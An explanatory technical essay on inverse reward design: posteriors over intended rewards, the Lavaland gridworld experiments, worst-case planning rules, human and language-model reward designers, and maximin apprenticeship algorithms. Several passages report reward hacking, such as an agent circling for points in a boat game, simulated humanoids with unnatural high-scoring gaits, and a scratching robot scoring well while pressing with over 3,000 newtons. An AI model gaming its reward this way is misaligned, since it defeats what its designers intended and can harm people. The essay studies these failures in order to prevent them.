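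No training route crosses lava, so the lava weight adds nothing to the numerator or to any term of Z(w). The table is the same for all three lava weights, so their posterior probabilities are still 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The designer wrote 0 for lava, but writing −20 would have given the same probabilities. Raising β to 3 makes the robot 99.8 percent sure about grass but doesn't change its beliefs about lava.

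The robot's beliefs about lava therefore come entirely from whoever chose the prior. Inverse reward design doesn't detect that lava is dangerous. It stops the robot from treating an arbitrary number as a fact, and whether the robot then crosses depends on the prior and, as in case one, on the planner. (If the prior linked the two terrains, for instance because people who dislike grass tend to dislike lava more, evidence about grass would also shift the beliefs about lava.)

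A robot can be uncertain about a feature's weight even if the feature was present in training. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, imagine a flight-shopping assistant whose designer dislikes layovers and overnight flights. She adjusts the weights for price and layovers until the assistant picks the right flight, but forgets to penalize overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one. The assistant can learn from her reward only which flight was best in training, not whether she would pay more to avoid flying overnight.

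Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize their idea as treating rewards that lead to similar training behavior as equally likely. This holds exactly for proxies but only approximately for intended rewards. Suppose the intended grass weight could also be −10. The long route would still be best, but a mistake would lose 16 points instead of 2, so the designer would be less likely to make one. The chance that she chooses her proxy rises from 29 to 33 percent, so the posterior slightly favors the intended reward under which a mistake loses more points.

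### Two sensors that agree in training

A variant of this example replaces the lava with a second grass sensor. The two sensors have weights a and b, and in training both respond to every grass cell. A grass cell is then worth a + b, and no training route can reveal how that total is divided between the two weights.

Suppose the designer puts −3 on the first sensor and 0 on the second. The intended weights could be (−3, 0), (−1.5, −1.5) or (0, −3), which all explain her choice equally well. Suppose also that these three pairs and three similar pairs that sum to −1 are equally likely at first, and that the designer chooses her proxy from the same six. Given her choice, each pair that sums to −3 has a posterior probability of 29 percent, and each of the others has 4 percent.

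Later the robot reaches ground where only the second sensor responds. The literal proxy assigns no penalty there. Under the posterior, the penalty averages about 1.4 points and has a 29 percent chance of being 3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use sensors like these to model reward hacking, in which a measure that tracks the goal in training stops tracking it elsewhere. They compare this to a boat-racing game where a high score usually goes with winning, until an agent finds a way to collect points by going in circles.

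Changing the lava weight, or moving weight from one sensor to the other, alters the value of every training trajectory by the same amount. This multiplies the numerator and every term of Z(w) by the same factor, which cancels, so the change in the weights is undetectable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same cancellation to prove that adding a constant to a feature's total on every training trajectory leaves the posterior unchanged. Worst-case planning, as the driving simulator showed, can still be affected by the arbitrary choice of a feature's zero point.

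### Computing the normalizing constant

In the example, Z(w) has six terms. With continuous weights, it becomes an integral over all possible proxies, and evaluating the integrand at each one requires solving a planning problem to find μ(w̃). Z(w) also depends on w, so it doesn't cancel when a program compares two candidate values of w. The posterior has another constant, which sums over intended rewards, but Mindermann and colleagues point out that computing this one requires no further planning.

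One approximation samples a limited number of proxies, finds the behavior each produces in training, and sums over those. The behaviors don't depend on the intended weights, so a program can store them and reuse them for every candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to add the candidate's own best behavior to the sum:

$$\hat Z(w) = \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \mu(w)\big) + \sum_{i} \exp\big(\beta\, w \cdot \mu(w_i)\big)$$

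The published formula leaves the exponential off the first term, apparently by mistake. The paper doesn't explain why adding the candidate's own behavior helps, but the grass example suggests a reason. If three proxies are sampled, there is a one-in-eight chance that all of them produce the long route. The sum is then the same for both grass weights, and the robot learns nothing. Adding the candidate's own behavior puts the shortcut back in the sum for a grass weight of −1, which raises the posterior for −3 from 50 to 72 percent. It also requires solving one more planning problem per candidate.

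The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories, raised to the power β:

$$\hat P(w \mid \tilde w) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\exp\big(w \cdot \mu(\tilde w)\big)}{\int_\xi \exp\big(w \cdot \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi}\right)^{\beta} P(w)$$

Here φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along trajectory ξ. The fraction in brackets comes from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that an expert's chance of taking a trajectory rises exponentially with its reward. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, records the feature expectations, and infers the reward as if it had watched β expert demonstrations with those totals, where β is larger for a more reliable designer.

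In the grass example with β = 1, this gives the same 88 percent as the exact calculation, because equal numbers of proxies lead to each route. In general, the two results differ because the integral includes trajectories that no proxy would produce.

### What the model assumes about designers

The posterior is only as good as the model of how the designer chose her reward. She has to be nearly rational, with independent errors, and the robot has to know the training environment and how she expected it to plan there. The intended reward has to be at least nearly linear in the features, and the prior has to give it some probability. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if Lavaland, their gridworld, encoded terrain as red, green and blue color values, probably no linear reward would come close to the intended one.

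Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students. Each had an hour to write a reward for a small gridworld in which an agent has to keep itself fed but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward had to work wherever the food and water were. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 percent of the final rewards led to optimal behavior, compared with 47 percent when they were in opposite corners. Booth and colleagues take this as support for inverse reward design, since many of the rewards were right in some environments and wrong in others.

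The participants' errors fit the model less well. Most of them, again 83 percent, rated how good each situation was and used the ratings as rewards, often without considering how rewards add up over time. One gave 0.3 points per step for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. According to the exponential model, a designer would almost never write a reward that led to such a bad result in training. A robot using the model would therefore infer that the designer wanted it to stay at the water. More proxies from the same person wouldn't correct this, because the same misunderstanding would affect all of them.

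Booth and colleagues also ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well an agent learned the task with each, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. If the robot's model of the agent uses the wrong discount factor, the robot may assume that a proxy produced behavior the designer never saw. Such details are not easy to recover afterwards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers and found only one that fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

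The linear form matches practice better. In the same review, all eight papers whose authors described their design process used a linear reward and adjusted it by trial and error.

Designers' reliability also depends on the feedback they get. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander so that they matched an expert's preferences between video clips. Agents trained on the resulting rewards touched down on the pad 20 percent of the time on average. The average was 63 percent for participants who also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. The groups had only five and six people, and results within each varied widely. Training took too long to run during the session, so nobody saw the behavior their weights would produce. Inverse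 reward design assumes that designers choose weights for the behavior those weights produce, so its model doesn't describe these participants well.

### Tests with human designers

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had no human designers in their experiments and left such studies to future work. A year later, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, tested the inference with people recruited online. Their main interest was an easier way to write rewards. Instead of one reward that works in every training environment, the designer writes a separate one for each. The robot multiplies the likelihoods together:

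$$P(w \mid \tilde w_1, \dots, \tilde w_N) \;\propto\; P(w) \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, M_i)$$

Each proxy is evidence about the terrains in its own environment. If one environment has dirt and grass and another has dirt and lava, the second proxy moves the lava weight away from its prior.

Thirty participants used sliders to set terrain weights for five gridworlds, once for each gridworld separately and once for all five jointly. Ratner and colleagues then measured regret on 100 new maps. Another 60 participants did the same for a simulated robot arm that had to keep suitable distances from a person's head and torso, a vase and a table. Across the two studies, separate design took 51 percent less time on average and led to 70 percent less regret than joint design.

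Those figures combine the effects of separate design and of the inference. To isolate the effect of the inference, Ratner and colleagues also applied it to the jointly designed rewards. In the gridworlds, this lowered regret compared with following the same rewards literally, but regret remained higher than with separate design. They planned with the posterior mean throughout, so the improvement did not come from a worst-case rule.

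A follow-up experiment with 80 people supports the central idea more directly. For each gridworld, Ratner and colleagues estimated how many reward functions would produce the desired path. When there were many, people finished faster, but their rewards led to more regret on new maps. A reward that produces the right training behavior is weaker evidence about the intended reward when many different rewards would produce the same behavior.

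However, the participants didn't have to decide what they wanted, which removes one source of error that real designers face. Ratner and colleagues showed them the best path under a hidden reward and asked them to reproduce it. The gridworld had five terrains, and the study didn't hold any back for the test, so it has no equivalent of lava. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) also found that the posterior mean outperformed the literal proxy, but with simulated designers and a method that chose additional training environments.

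### Proxies written by language models

Language models now write many reward functions. *RDA* (2026) restates the reward design problem for this setting. An instruction takes the place of the intended reward, and a score measures how well the trained policy follows the instruction.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which uses IRD to mean iterative rather than inverse reward design, compares systems of this kind. One of them, Eureka, has a language model write several rewards, trains a policy on each, keeps the reward whose policy gets the highest benchmark score, and asks the model for revisions. In one round on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89 percent success and the worst led to 0 percent.

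This procedure resembles the model's nearly rational designer, except that it optimizes the benchmark score, which can itself be a poor proxy. Of 67 policies trained for humanoid walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters, both co-authors, judged all nine unnatural. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Inverse reward design applied to such a system would at best recover the benchmark's reward.

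Other recent work also treats the proxy as informative but flawed, but does not compute a posterior over intended rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a human-written reward and uses people's preferences to correct it only on transitions it rates too highly. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as a proxy for what the user wants. An agent can satisfy the prompt's wording while violating requirements the user never stated.

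Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it. Their model has no training environment. Given the intended reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts, so the agent has no context for judging which parts of the proxy to trust. They also assume that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. The information needed to avoid catastrophe is then at least inversely proportional to the best chance a capable agent has of reaching any particular outcome. In a complex world that chance is tiny, so the proxy must contain an enormous amount of information.

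The proof starts with proxies that already equal the average intended reward given the evidence, so planning with a posterior mean doesn't avoid the problem under these assumptions. The theorem doesn't cover worst-case planners, because which reward is worst depends on the environment.

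## The Lavaland experiments: planning for the worst sampled reward

Inverse reward design produces a posterior over rewards, but a robot still needs a rule for acting on that posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used worst-case planning as the rule and tested the combination in a gridworld called Lavaland. The robot moves up, down, left or right over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The designer is again Alice, who wants the robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass but doesn't think of lava.

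Her training map is 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps are 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass, which adds lava but keeps the same ratio of dirt to grass. The map generator favors layouts in which neighboring cells match, so terrain forms patches. It also penalizes layouts that stray from the intended mix, so all the test maps contain about the same amount of lava.

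### Four versions of the problem

Two of the four conditions use terrain indicators, features that equal 1 on one kind of terrain and 0 elsewhere. In the side-effects condition, dirt, grass, target and lava each have an indicator, and the lava indicator is always 0 in training.

In the reward-hacking condition, the robot has two sensors, each with indicators for dirt, grass and target. The sensors agree throughout training, but on the test maps one reads lava as a target and the other reads it as grass. If the proxy relies on the sensor that reads lava as a target, a robot that takes the proxy literally will head for the nearest lava. A cautious robot can't tell from the posterior which sensor Alice meant to reward, so it should prefer a target that both sensors recognize.

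A designer who never thought of lava wouldn't have built a lava indicator, so the other two conditions hide the terrain types. The robot sees each cell as a list of 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depends on the terrain. Alice intends a reward of +1 for a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observations condition, she uses 1,000 example observations to fit a linear function of the 50 numbers that predicts these values. In the classifier condition, a classifier labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the robot receives the value for that label.

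In the two conditions with clean indicators, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy's weights uniformly at random, so its lava weight was positive or negative by chance.

### How often the robots touched lava

The experiment measured only the share of runs in which the robot touched a lava cell. One robot maximized the proxy literally. Two others planned for the worst case over reward functions sampled from the posterior, one for each of the two approximations to the normalizing constant.

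Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, with clean indicators, the worst-case robots reliably avoided both the side effect and the reward hacking. The result was essentially the same with raw observations. The classifier condition was much harder for all three robots.

The results appear only as bars on a chart, so more precise figures aren't available. The chart's vertical axis runs to 40 percent for the clean indicators and 80 percent for the hidden terrain types. For scale, a path over ten cells picked at random from a map with 5 percent lava would touch lava about 40 percent of the time, and less often if the lava forms patches. A reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what the chart's error bars represented, but the published caption doesn't explain them.

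The raw-observations result is the most interesting of the four because no single input marks a cell as lava. Training behavior depends mainly on the average rewards of dirt, grass and target cells, which are only three combinations of the 50 weights. Two reward functions can match on all three averages and still assign different values to observations unlike any in training. The sampled rewards therefore give lava very different values, and the lowest is likely to be bad enough that a worst-case planner goes around the lava.

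The robot avoids lava in this condition without recognizing it, but this works only if lava looks unusual. If lava's 50 numbers resembled those of dirt, every sampled reward would assign lava about the same value as dirt, and the robot would drive across it.

### Why the classifier made it harder

The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels each lava cell as dirt, grass or target. Labeling just one conveniently placed lava cell as a target misleads the literal robot, because that cell then appears to be worth +1. If a map has five lava cells and each has a one in three chance of being labeled a target, the chance of at least one false target is 87 percent.

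The worst-case robots had a different problem. They look for a linear function of the 50 numbers that would explain the training behavior, but the robot in the training model plans with the classifier's labels, which aren't a linear function of those numbers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that the worst-case robots therefore have to find a linear reward that roughly matches the behavior and also work out how uncertain that reward is. Finding the reward is much easier when Alice defines her proxy on the raw observations, because the proxy is then already linear.

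In the paper's motivating story, Alice trains a perception system to identify terrain and then writes her reward in terms of its output. The classifier condition is the closest of the four to that story, and the method did worst there.

### The worst case of a path and the worst case of each step

Both versions of the planner start by drawing a batch of weights w₁, w₂, … from the posterior. The whole-trajectory version applies the maximin rule to complete paths:

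$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

The stepwise version takes the lowest reward separately in each state and then adds up the results:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_i\ w_i \cdot \phi(s_t)$$

Suppose the batch contains two rewards and a path crosses one cell of lava and one of mud:

| | Lava | Mud | Path total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sampled reward | −5 | +1 | −4 |
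| Second sampled reward | +1 | −5 | −4 |
| Lowest at each step | −5 | −5 | −10 |

The path is worth −4 to the whole-trajectory planner and −10 to the stepwise planner. If a detour is worth −6 under both rewards, the stepwise planner takes it even though the direct path is worth more under both sampled rewards. It is planning for a combined reward that isn't in the batch, with lava and mud both at −5. Huang and colleagues suggest that such planning may be too pessimistic.

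The stepwise version is easier to compute. The lowest reward in each state is a fixed number, so these numbers form an ordinary reward function that any standard planner can maximize. The whole-trajectory minimum doesn't split into a reward for each state, and for that version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest the linear-programming approach from apprenticeship learning.

They tried both versions before the main experiment and found the stepwise one substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the number of samples was limited. A stepwise planner can take the penalty for lava from one sample and the penalty for mud from another, whereas a whole-trajectory planner accounts for the full danger only if a single sample makes every terrain on the path bad.

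The difference can be large. Suppose that lava and mud each have an independent one-in-ten chance of being worth −20 and are otherwise worth 0. In a batch of 20 samples, there is a 77 percent chance that each terrain is worth −20 in at least one sample, and the stepwise planner then assigns the path its true worst case of −40. The chance that some sample has both at −20 is only 18 percent.

So the stepwise planner's pessimism can make up for a batch that is too small. In the example with −5 and +1, the batch contains no reward under which both terrains are bad. The stepwise planner's detour is sensible if the sampling just missed such rewards, but pointless if the posterior rules them out.

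The planner also becomes more cautious as the number of samples grows. On average, the lowest of 10 independent samples falls at about the 9th percentile of the distribution, and the lowest of 100 at about the 1st. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, relates the rule to value at risk, a measure that judges a choice by a chosen low percentile of its outcomes. Anyone who wants to reproduce the robots' caution needs to know the number of samples, which the Lavaland paper doesn't report.

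### Why the planner needs a zero point

On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hadfield-Menell recalled that the first attempt at risk-averse planning "totally failed" and that it took a long time to find out why. The cause was the arbitrary zero point of the sampled rewards.

When a planner chooses between two actions with features φ₁ and φ₂, subtracting φ₂ from both gives the second action a score of 0 under every sampled reward. The first action scores wᵢ · (φ₁ − φ₂), which is positive only when it is better than the second under wᵢ. A maximin planner therefore chooses the first action only if it is better under every sampled reward. If it is better under 999 samples out of 1,000, the planner still takes the second. Subtracting φ₁ instead reverses this, so the planner chooses the second action only if it is better under every sample. Which action is better under each sample is the same in both cases,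 and a planner that maximizes the average reward would make the same choice in both.

Adding a constant to a reward doesn't change its posterior probability if the constant raises the value of every training path equally, so the posterior doesn't determine where a reward's zero lies. Each sampled reward therefore includes a different arbitrary constant, and taking the minimum tends to select the reward with the lowest constant instead of the one that penalizes lava most.

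Perfect inference would not remove the problem, though Hadfield-Menell suggests it would because the arbitrary constants would cancel. They cancel in an average, but a minimum over all possible constants has no lower limit, so every path would look infinitely bad. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves a related result for rewards inferred from an expert: unless the set of possible rewards is bounded, the worst-case objective diverges for every policy, so any policy counts as a solution.

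### Three reference points

The remedy is to subtract from each sampled reward the value of something that all of them should agree on:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ \big[\,w_i \cdot \phi(\xi) - c_i\,\big]$$

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three choices for cᵢ:

- The initial state. Its features become zero, so staying put scores 0 under every reward, and the robot tries to stay where it is when the samples disagree strongly.
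- The training feature counts. Here cᵢ is the value of the behavior that the proxy produced in training, and an uncertain robot tries to collect the same features as it did there.
- A normalizing constant, the logarithm of the sum of exp(wᵢ · φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. This roughly adjusts for how much reward is available in the map under each set of weights.

Using the training feature counts gives relative maximin, as in the driving simulator, except that the robot's own training behavior replaces the expert's. Using the normalizing constant gives something close to minimax regret. The constant is a sum made up mostly of the best trajectories' terms, so its logarithm is near the value of the best trajectory, and subtracting that logarithm leaves approximately the negative of the regret.

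The training feature counts did best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually lets the robot find a path much like those it took in training, even with some lava around. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

A small example shows how the reference point can matter. Suppose the robot starts on dirt and has two routes of five cells each. The lava route has three cells of dirt, one of lava and the target. The grass route has two cells of dirt, two of grass and the target. In training, the robot crossed three cells of dirt and one of grass to reach a target. The two sampled rewards, A and B, both give 0 for dirt and −1 for grass. Reward A gives +10 for the target and −6 for lava, while reward B gives +2 for the target and +1 for lava.

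| Reference point | Lava route under A, B | Grass route under A, B | Whole-trajectory choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 4, 3 | 8, 0 | Lava |
| Training feature counts | −5, 2 | −1, −1 | Grass |
| Normalizing constant | −4, 0 | 0, −3 | Grass |

(The last row treats the two routes as the only trajectories and rounds to whole numbers.)

When the initial state is the reference point, reward B is the worst case for both routes, mainly because it gives less for reaching the target. B also happens to favor lava, so the whole-trajectory planner takes the route through lava. The target's value shouldn't affect the choice, since both routes reach the target. Subtracting the value of the training path, which also ends at a target, cancels out the target's value.

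A stepwise planner avoids the lava in this example even with the initial state as the reference point. It values the target at 2, lava at −6 and grass at −1, so the lava route totals −4 and the grass route totals 0.

Whoever picks the reference point also decides what the robot does when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that the robot can't work out this fallback for itself, because it would need the fallback precisely when it doesn't know what to do.

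Liu and colleagues still had to make this choice in 2026. They shifted and scaled every candidate reward to have an average of zero and a variance of one over the behavior of a reference policy. Setting the average to zero serves the same purpose as subtracting the training feature counts. Fixing the variance also keeps a reward from being the worst case only because its numbers are large.

### Caution without a cost

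The Lavaland experiment counts only contact with lava, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. This matters in practice because the initial-state reference point encourages an uncertain robot to stay where it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't report how often the robots reached a target, how long their detours were or how well they scored under the intended reward. With lava on only 5 percent of the map, a safe detour was probably short in most cases, but the published results don't show whether it was.

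Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, measured the lost reward in a 12-by-12 gridworld where simulated human answers gradually narrowed the posterior. One planner maximized the average of the sampled rewards. The cautious planners either used the stepwise minimum over 10 or 100 samples or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the average reward in each state. Another planner was given the intended reward and served as the benchmark.

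While the posterior was still wide, the cautious planners gave up a lot of reward. In the example routes that Liampas plots, the planner with a minimum over 100 samples stayed close to the start, as did the one with a heavy variance penalty. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". A planner with a light variance penalty lost less reward and had lower variance than either version of the stepwise minimum, but it still earned much less than the averaging planner until the posterior had almost settled on the intended reward. The gap closed at about the time the averaging planner became optimal, when little uncertainty remained.

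Liampas measured safety by how much a path's value varied across the posterior, not by the harm it did under the intended reward. When new features kept appearing, the cautious planner's variance was about half the averaging planner's while the robot was still very uncertain. The experiment therefore shows that the cautious robots gave up a lot of reward for more predictable results, but it doesn't show how many disasters they avoided.

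### Choosing the planner in advance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose the planner for the main Lavaland experiment by testing all six combinations of the two minimums and three reference points in the side-effects and reward-hacking conditions. The literal robot had no settings to tune. Picking the best of six favors variants that were lucky as well as good, so the results in those two conditions may somewhat overstate the planner's performance. The hidden-terrain conditions were not used in the selection, so they are a fairer test. The planner did well there with raw observations and much less well with the classifier.

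The preliminary comparison also suggests that these choices greatly affect the results. Its chart, which Hadfield-Menell reprints, has an axis that runs to 80 percent, while the axis for the clean-indicator conditions in the main experiment runs to 40 percent. If each axis was scaled to fit its bars, some of the worst-case planners touched lava more often than the robot that followed the proxy literally.

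### Why not use the average?

The main experiment compares worst-case planning over the posterior with following the proxy literally. It doesn't include a robot that maximizes the average reward over the same posterior, so it can't separate the effect of the worst-case rule from the effect of the inference.

In his interview with AXRP, Hadfield-Menell took the view that an averaging robot would behave much like the literal one. It would give unfamiliar terrain its average value under the prior and might drive straight through. This is plausible. Suppose the lava indicator's weight averages zero, and the robot knows that dirt is worth +0.1 and grass −0.2. An averaging robot would prefer dirt to lava but cross lava to avoid an equal stretch of grass. Planning for the worst sampled reward therefore probably explains much of why the robot avoids lava in Lavaland, though this is an argument and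 not a measurement.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, asked why a robot shouldn't simply maximize expected utility. Hadfield-Menell replied that the experiments used a Gaussian prior out of convenience. Such a prior is symmetric, so it makes a very good surprise as likely as an equally bad one. Some real failures are catastrophic or irreversible, and risk aversion can account for these without specifying exactly how likely they are. Filan objected that giving more probability to extreme values wouldn't help if the distribution remained symmetric. Hadfield-Menell agreed that the extra probability would have to be on the bad side, and thought that changing the planner's objective might be easier than designing such a prior.

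On this account, the worst-case rule substitutes for a better prior. Researchers could test this by giving an averaging planner a prior in which unfamiliar terrain is more likely to be terrible than wonderful, then comparing it with the worst-case planner on the same maps. If the averaging planner avoided lava just as well, designers could adjust its caution by changing explicit probabilities instead of the number of samples.

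### Lava and gold

All the unforeseen terrain in Lavaland was harmful, so the experiment can't distinguish a robot that avoids harm from one that avoids anything new. A program that had no model of rewards and never entered cells unlike those in training would also do well.

Hadfield-Menell points out in the AXRP interview that, given the robot's information, the unfamiliar terrain could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it straight to its goal. The posterior is the same whether the terrain is lava or a magic carpet, so a planner that takes the minimum over samples will treat them alike. Suppose the new terrain is equally likely to have a higher or lower value than a familiar alternative under each sampled reward. With 10 independent samples, the chance that its value is higher under all of them is 1 in 1,024, and otherwise the robot takes the familiar route.

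Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold. How much it matters depends on how often surprises are good. If lava scores 20 points less than the familiar route and gold scores 20 points more, avoiding all unfamiliar terrain raises the average score only when more than half of that terrain is lava. In Lavaland, all of it was lava. The researchers expected that robots would eventually have to ask their designers follow-up questions instead of relying on caution alone.

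## Worst-case planning over every reward an expert's behavior allows

If a robot plans for the worst sampled reward, its caution depends on how many samples it draws. Huang and colleagues use neither samples nor probabilities. Their agent observes an expert, keeps every reward function under which the expert did nearly as well as possible, and maximizes its own value under the worst of them.

### Rewards that fit the expert

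Write μ_E for the expert's feature expectations. The plausible set is

$$W = \{\, w \in [-1,1]^k \;:\; w \cdot \mu_E \ \ge\ w \cdot \mu(\pi) - \varepsilon \ \text{ for every policy } \pi \,\}$$

so the expert may fall short of the best policy by at most ε. Each policy contributes one linear inequality, which makes W convex. Later papers call such a set the feasible set, and *Reward Compatibility* (2025) gives one version for optimal experts and another for suboptimal ones.

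Planning with W gains little in the expert's own environment. Under the weights in W that are worst for the expert, no policy beats the expert by more than ε, so no policy's worst case can be more than ε above the expert's. If ε is zero, copying the expert is already a maximin policy. The method is more useful in a new environment, where copying may be impossible. W still applies there if both environments use the same features.

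The experts can also work in different environments. Expert i then contributes the inequalities for environment i, with a separate margin ε_i, and W contains only the weights that satisfy all of them. Suppose one expert crosses two cells of gravel to avoid one cell of mud, and an expert in another environment crosses one cell of sand to avoid two of gravel. Without discounting, the first choice gives 2g ≥ m − ε₁ and the second gives s ≥ 2g − ε₂. Together they imply s ≥ m − ε₁ − ε₂, which compares sand with mud even though neither expert chose between them.

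Huang and colleagues count it as an advantage that the experts may disagree. If one expert always prefers a cell of gravel to a cell of mud and another always does the reverse, the inequalities leave only rewards in which g and m differ by at most ε. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, so W never becomes empty. The agent therefore gets no warning that one expert was badly wrong, even though the intended reward may no longer be in W.

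Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study the same kind of intersection when all the demonstrators share one environment and none is optimal. They prove that a new demonstrator shrinks the intersection if it spends enough time in state-action pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited and its error margin is small enough. For example, suppose rewards are scaled to sum to 1 and earlier demonstrators visited 10 state-action pairs. A new demonstrator that spends 30 percent of its time outside those pairs is sure to shrink the intersection if its error margin is below 0.03.

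In one of Kim and colleagues' gridworlds, each demonstrator knew how to use only one of 20 portals. Under the learned reward, the truly optimal policy appeared to fall short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With a maximum-entropy method fitted to the same kind of data, the shortfall dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems with five demonstrators, each able to use one of five tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 percent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 percent with all five. These results support intersecting the constraints, but they don't test worst-case planning, because Kim and colleagues pick a single reward from the set, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a poor baseline policy.

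### Leaving the expert's route

In Huang and colleagues' two-route example, the expert takes the top route, which is worth 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. The example sets ε to 25, so both rewards are plausible even though the expert falls 20 points short under the second. A reviewer of the paper asked why apprenticeship learning would keep the top route when absolute maximin leaves it. It does so because methods like MWAL measure each route against the expert's.

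The agent leaves the expert's route because of the margin ε. If the reward is a mixture with share λ on the second reward, the top route is worth 100 − 30λ, and the expert's shortfall is 30λ − 10 whenever that is positive. Limiting the shortfall to ε gives the top route a worst value of 90 − ε, for any ε up to 20. The two routes tie when ε = 0, and the agent prefers the bottom route with any larger margin. An averaging planner would also take the bottom route unless the first reward had a probability above two-thirds, so this example doesn't distinguish worst-case planning from averaging.

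The example also depends on allowing only mixtures of the two rewards. Suppose the reward could be any combination a·w₁ + b·w₂ with a and b between −1 and 1, the range that Huang and colleagues use for weights. Then a = b = −1 is also consistent with the expert's behavior, because it gives the top route a total reward of −170 and the bottom route −180. This is the worst case for both routes, so absolute maximin now chooses the top route, as the expert does.

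### Two algorithms

Finding the maximin policy means solving

$$\max_{\mu,\,z}\ z \quad \text{such that} \quad z \le w \cdot \mu \ \text{ for every } w \in W$$

where μ has to be the feature expectations of some policy. This is a linear program, but it has far too many constraints to write down. The exact algorithm uses separation oracles instead. A separation oracle is a procedure that takes a point and either confirms that it lies in a convex set or returns a linear inequality that every point in the set satisfies and this one violates.

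The oracle for W needs only an ordinary planner:

1. Find the best policy π for the candidate weights.
2. If π beats the expert by at most ε, accept the candidate, since no other policy can beat the expert by more.
3. Otherwise, reject the candidate and return the inequality w · (μ_E − μ(π)) ≥ −ε.

The other oracle must decide whether some policy can achieve given feature expectations. A planner maximizes linear functions over the set of achievable feature expectations, and a classical theorem shows how to turn any efficient procedure for this into a separation oracle.

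The ellipsoid method then solves the program. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the solution and tests the center. If an oracle rejects the center, it returns an inequality that cuts away part of the ellipsoid, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller one. The whole algorithm runs in polynomial time if the planner does. It outputs a list of feature expectations, which the agent achieves by mixing policies that the planner found during the search. The algorithm is still slow in practice because the oracles run their own ellipsoid searches inside the main one.

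The second algorithm, follow-the-perturbed-leader, plays the game in T rounds. Each round has two steps:

1. The agent adds up the opponent's past weights, adds a random number between 0 and k√T to each total, and plans for the resulting reward.
2. The opponent adds up the agent's past feature expectations, adds noise in the same way, and picks the weights in W that give this total the lowest value.

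The final policy picks one of the T policies at random. MWAL's update would be impractical here because it keeps a number for each of the opponent's basic options. In MWAL these options are the k features, but here they are the corners of W, and there can be exponentially many of them.

With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the final policy's worst-case value is within

$$\frac{k^2\,\big(6 + 4\sqrt{\ln(1/\xi)}\big)}{\sqrt{T}}$$

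of the best possible, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. With five features, 5,000 rounds and 90 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6. The proof takes feature totals to be at most 1, so every policy's value lies between −5 and 5, and a bound of 4.6 guarantees almost nothing. Getting it down to 0.5 would take more than 400,000 rounds.

The algorithm seems to do much better than its bound. On a 50-by-50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to converge after 325 rounds, which took about 55 minutes on a desktop computer. (For the search over W, the experiments replaced the ellipsoid method with a faster cutting-plane method.)

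### One reward for the whole route

Huang and colleagues' method makes the opponent choose one set of weights for the entire environment, unlike the stepwise planner in Lavaland, which they think may be too pessimistic. Regan and Boutilier had earlier made a similar objection about regret, arguing that an opponent has too much power if it can set the reward independently at each stage.

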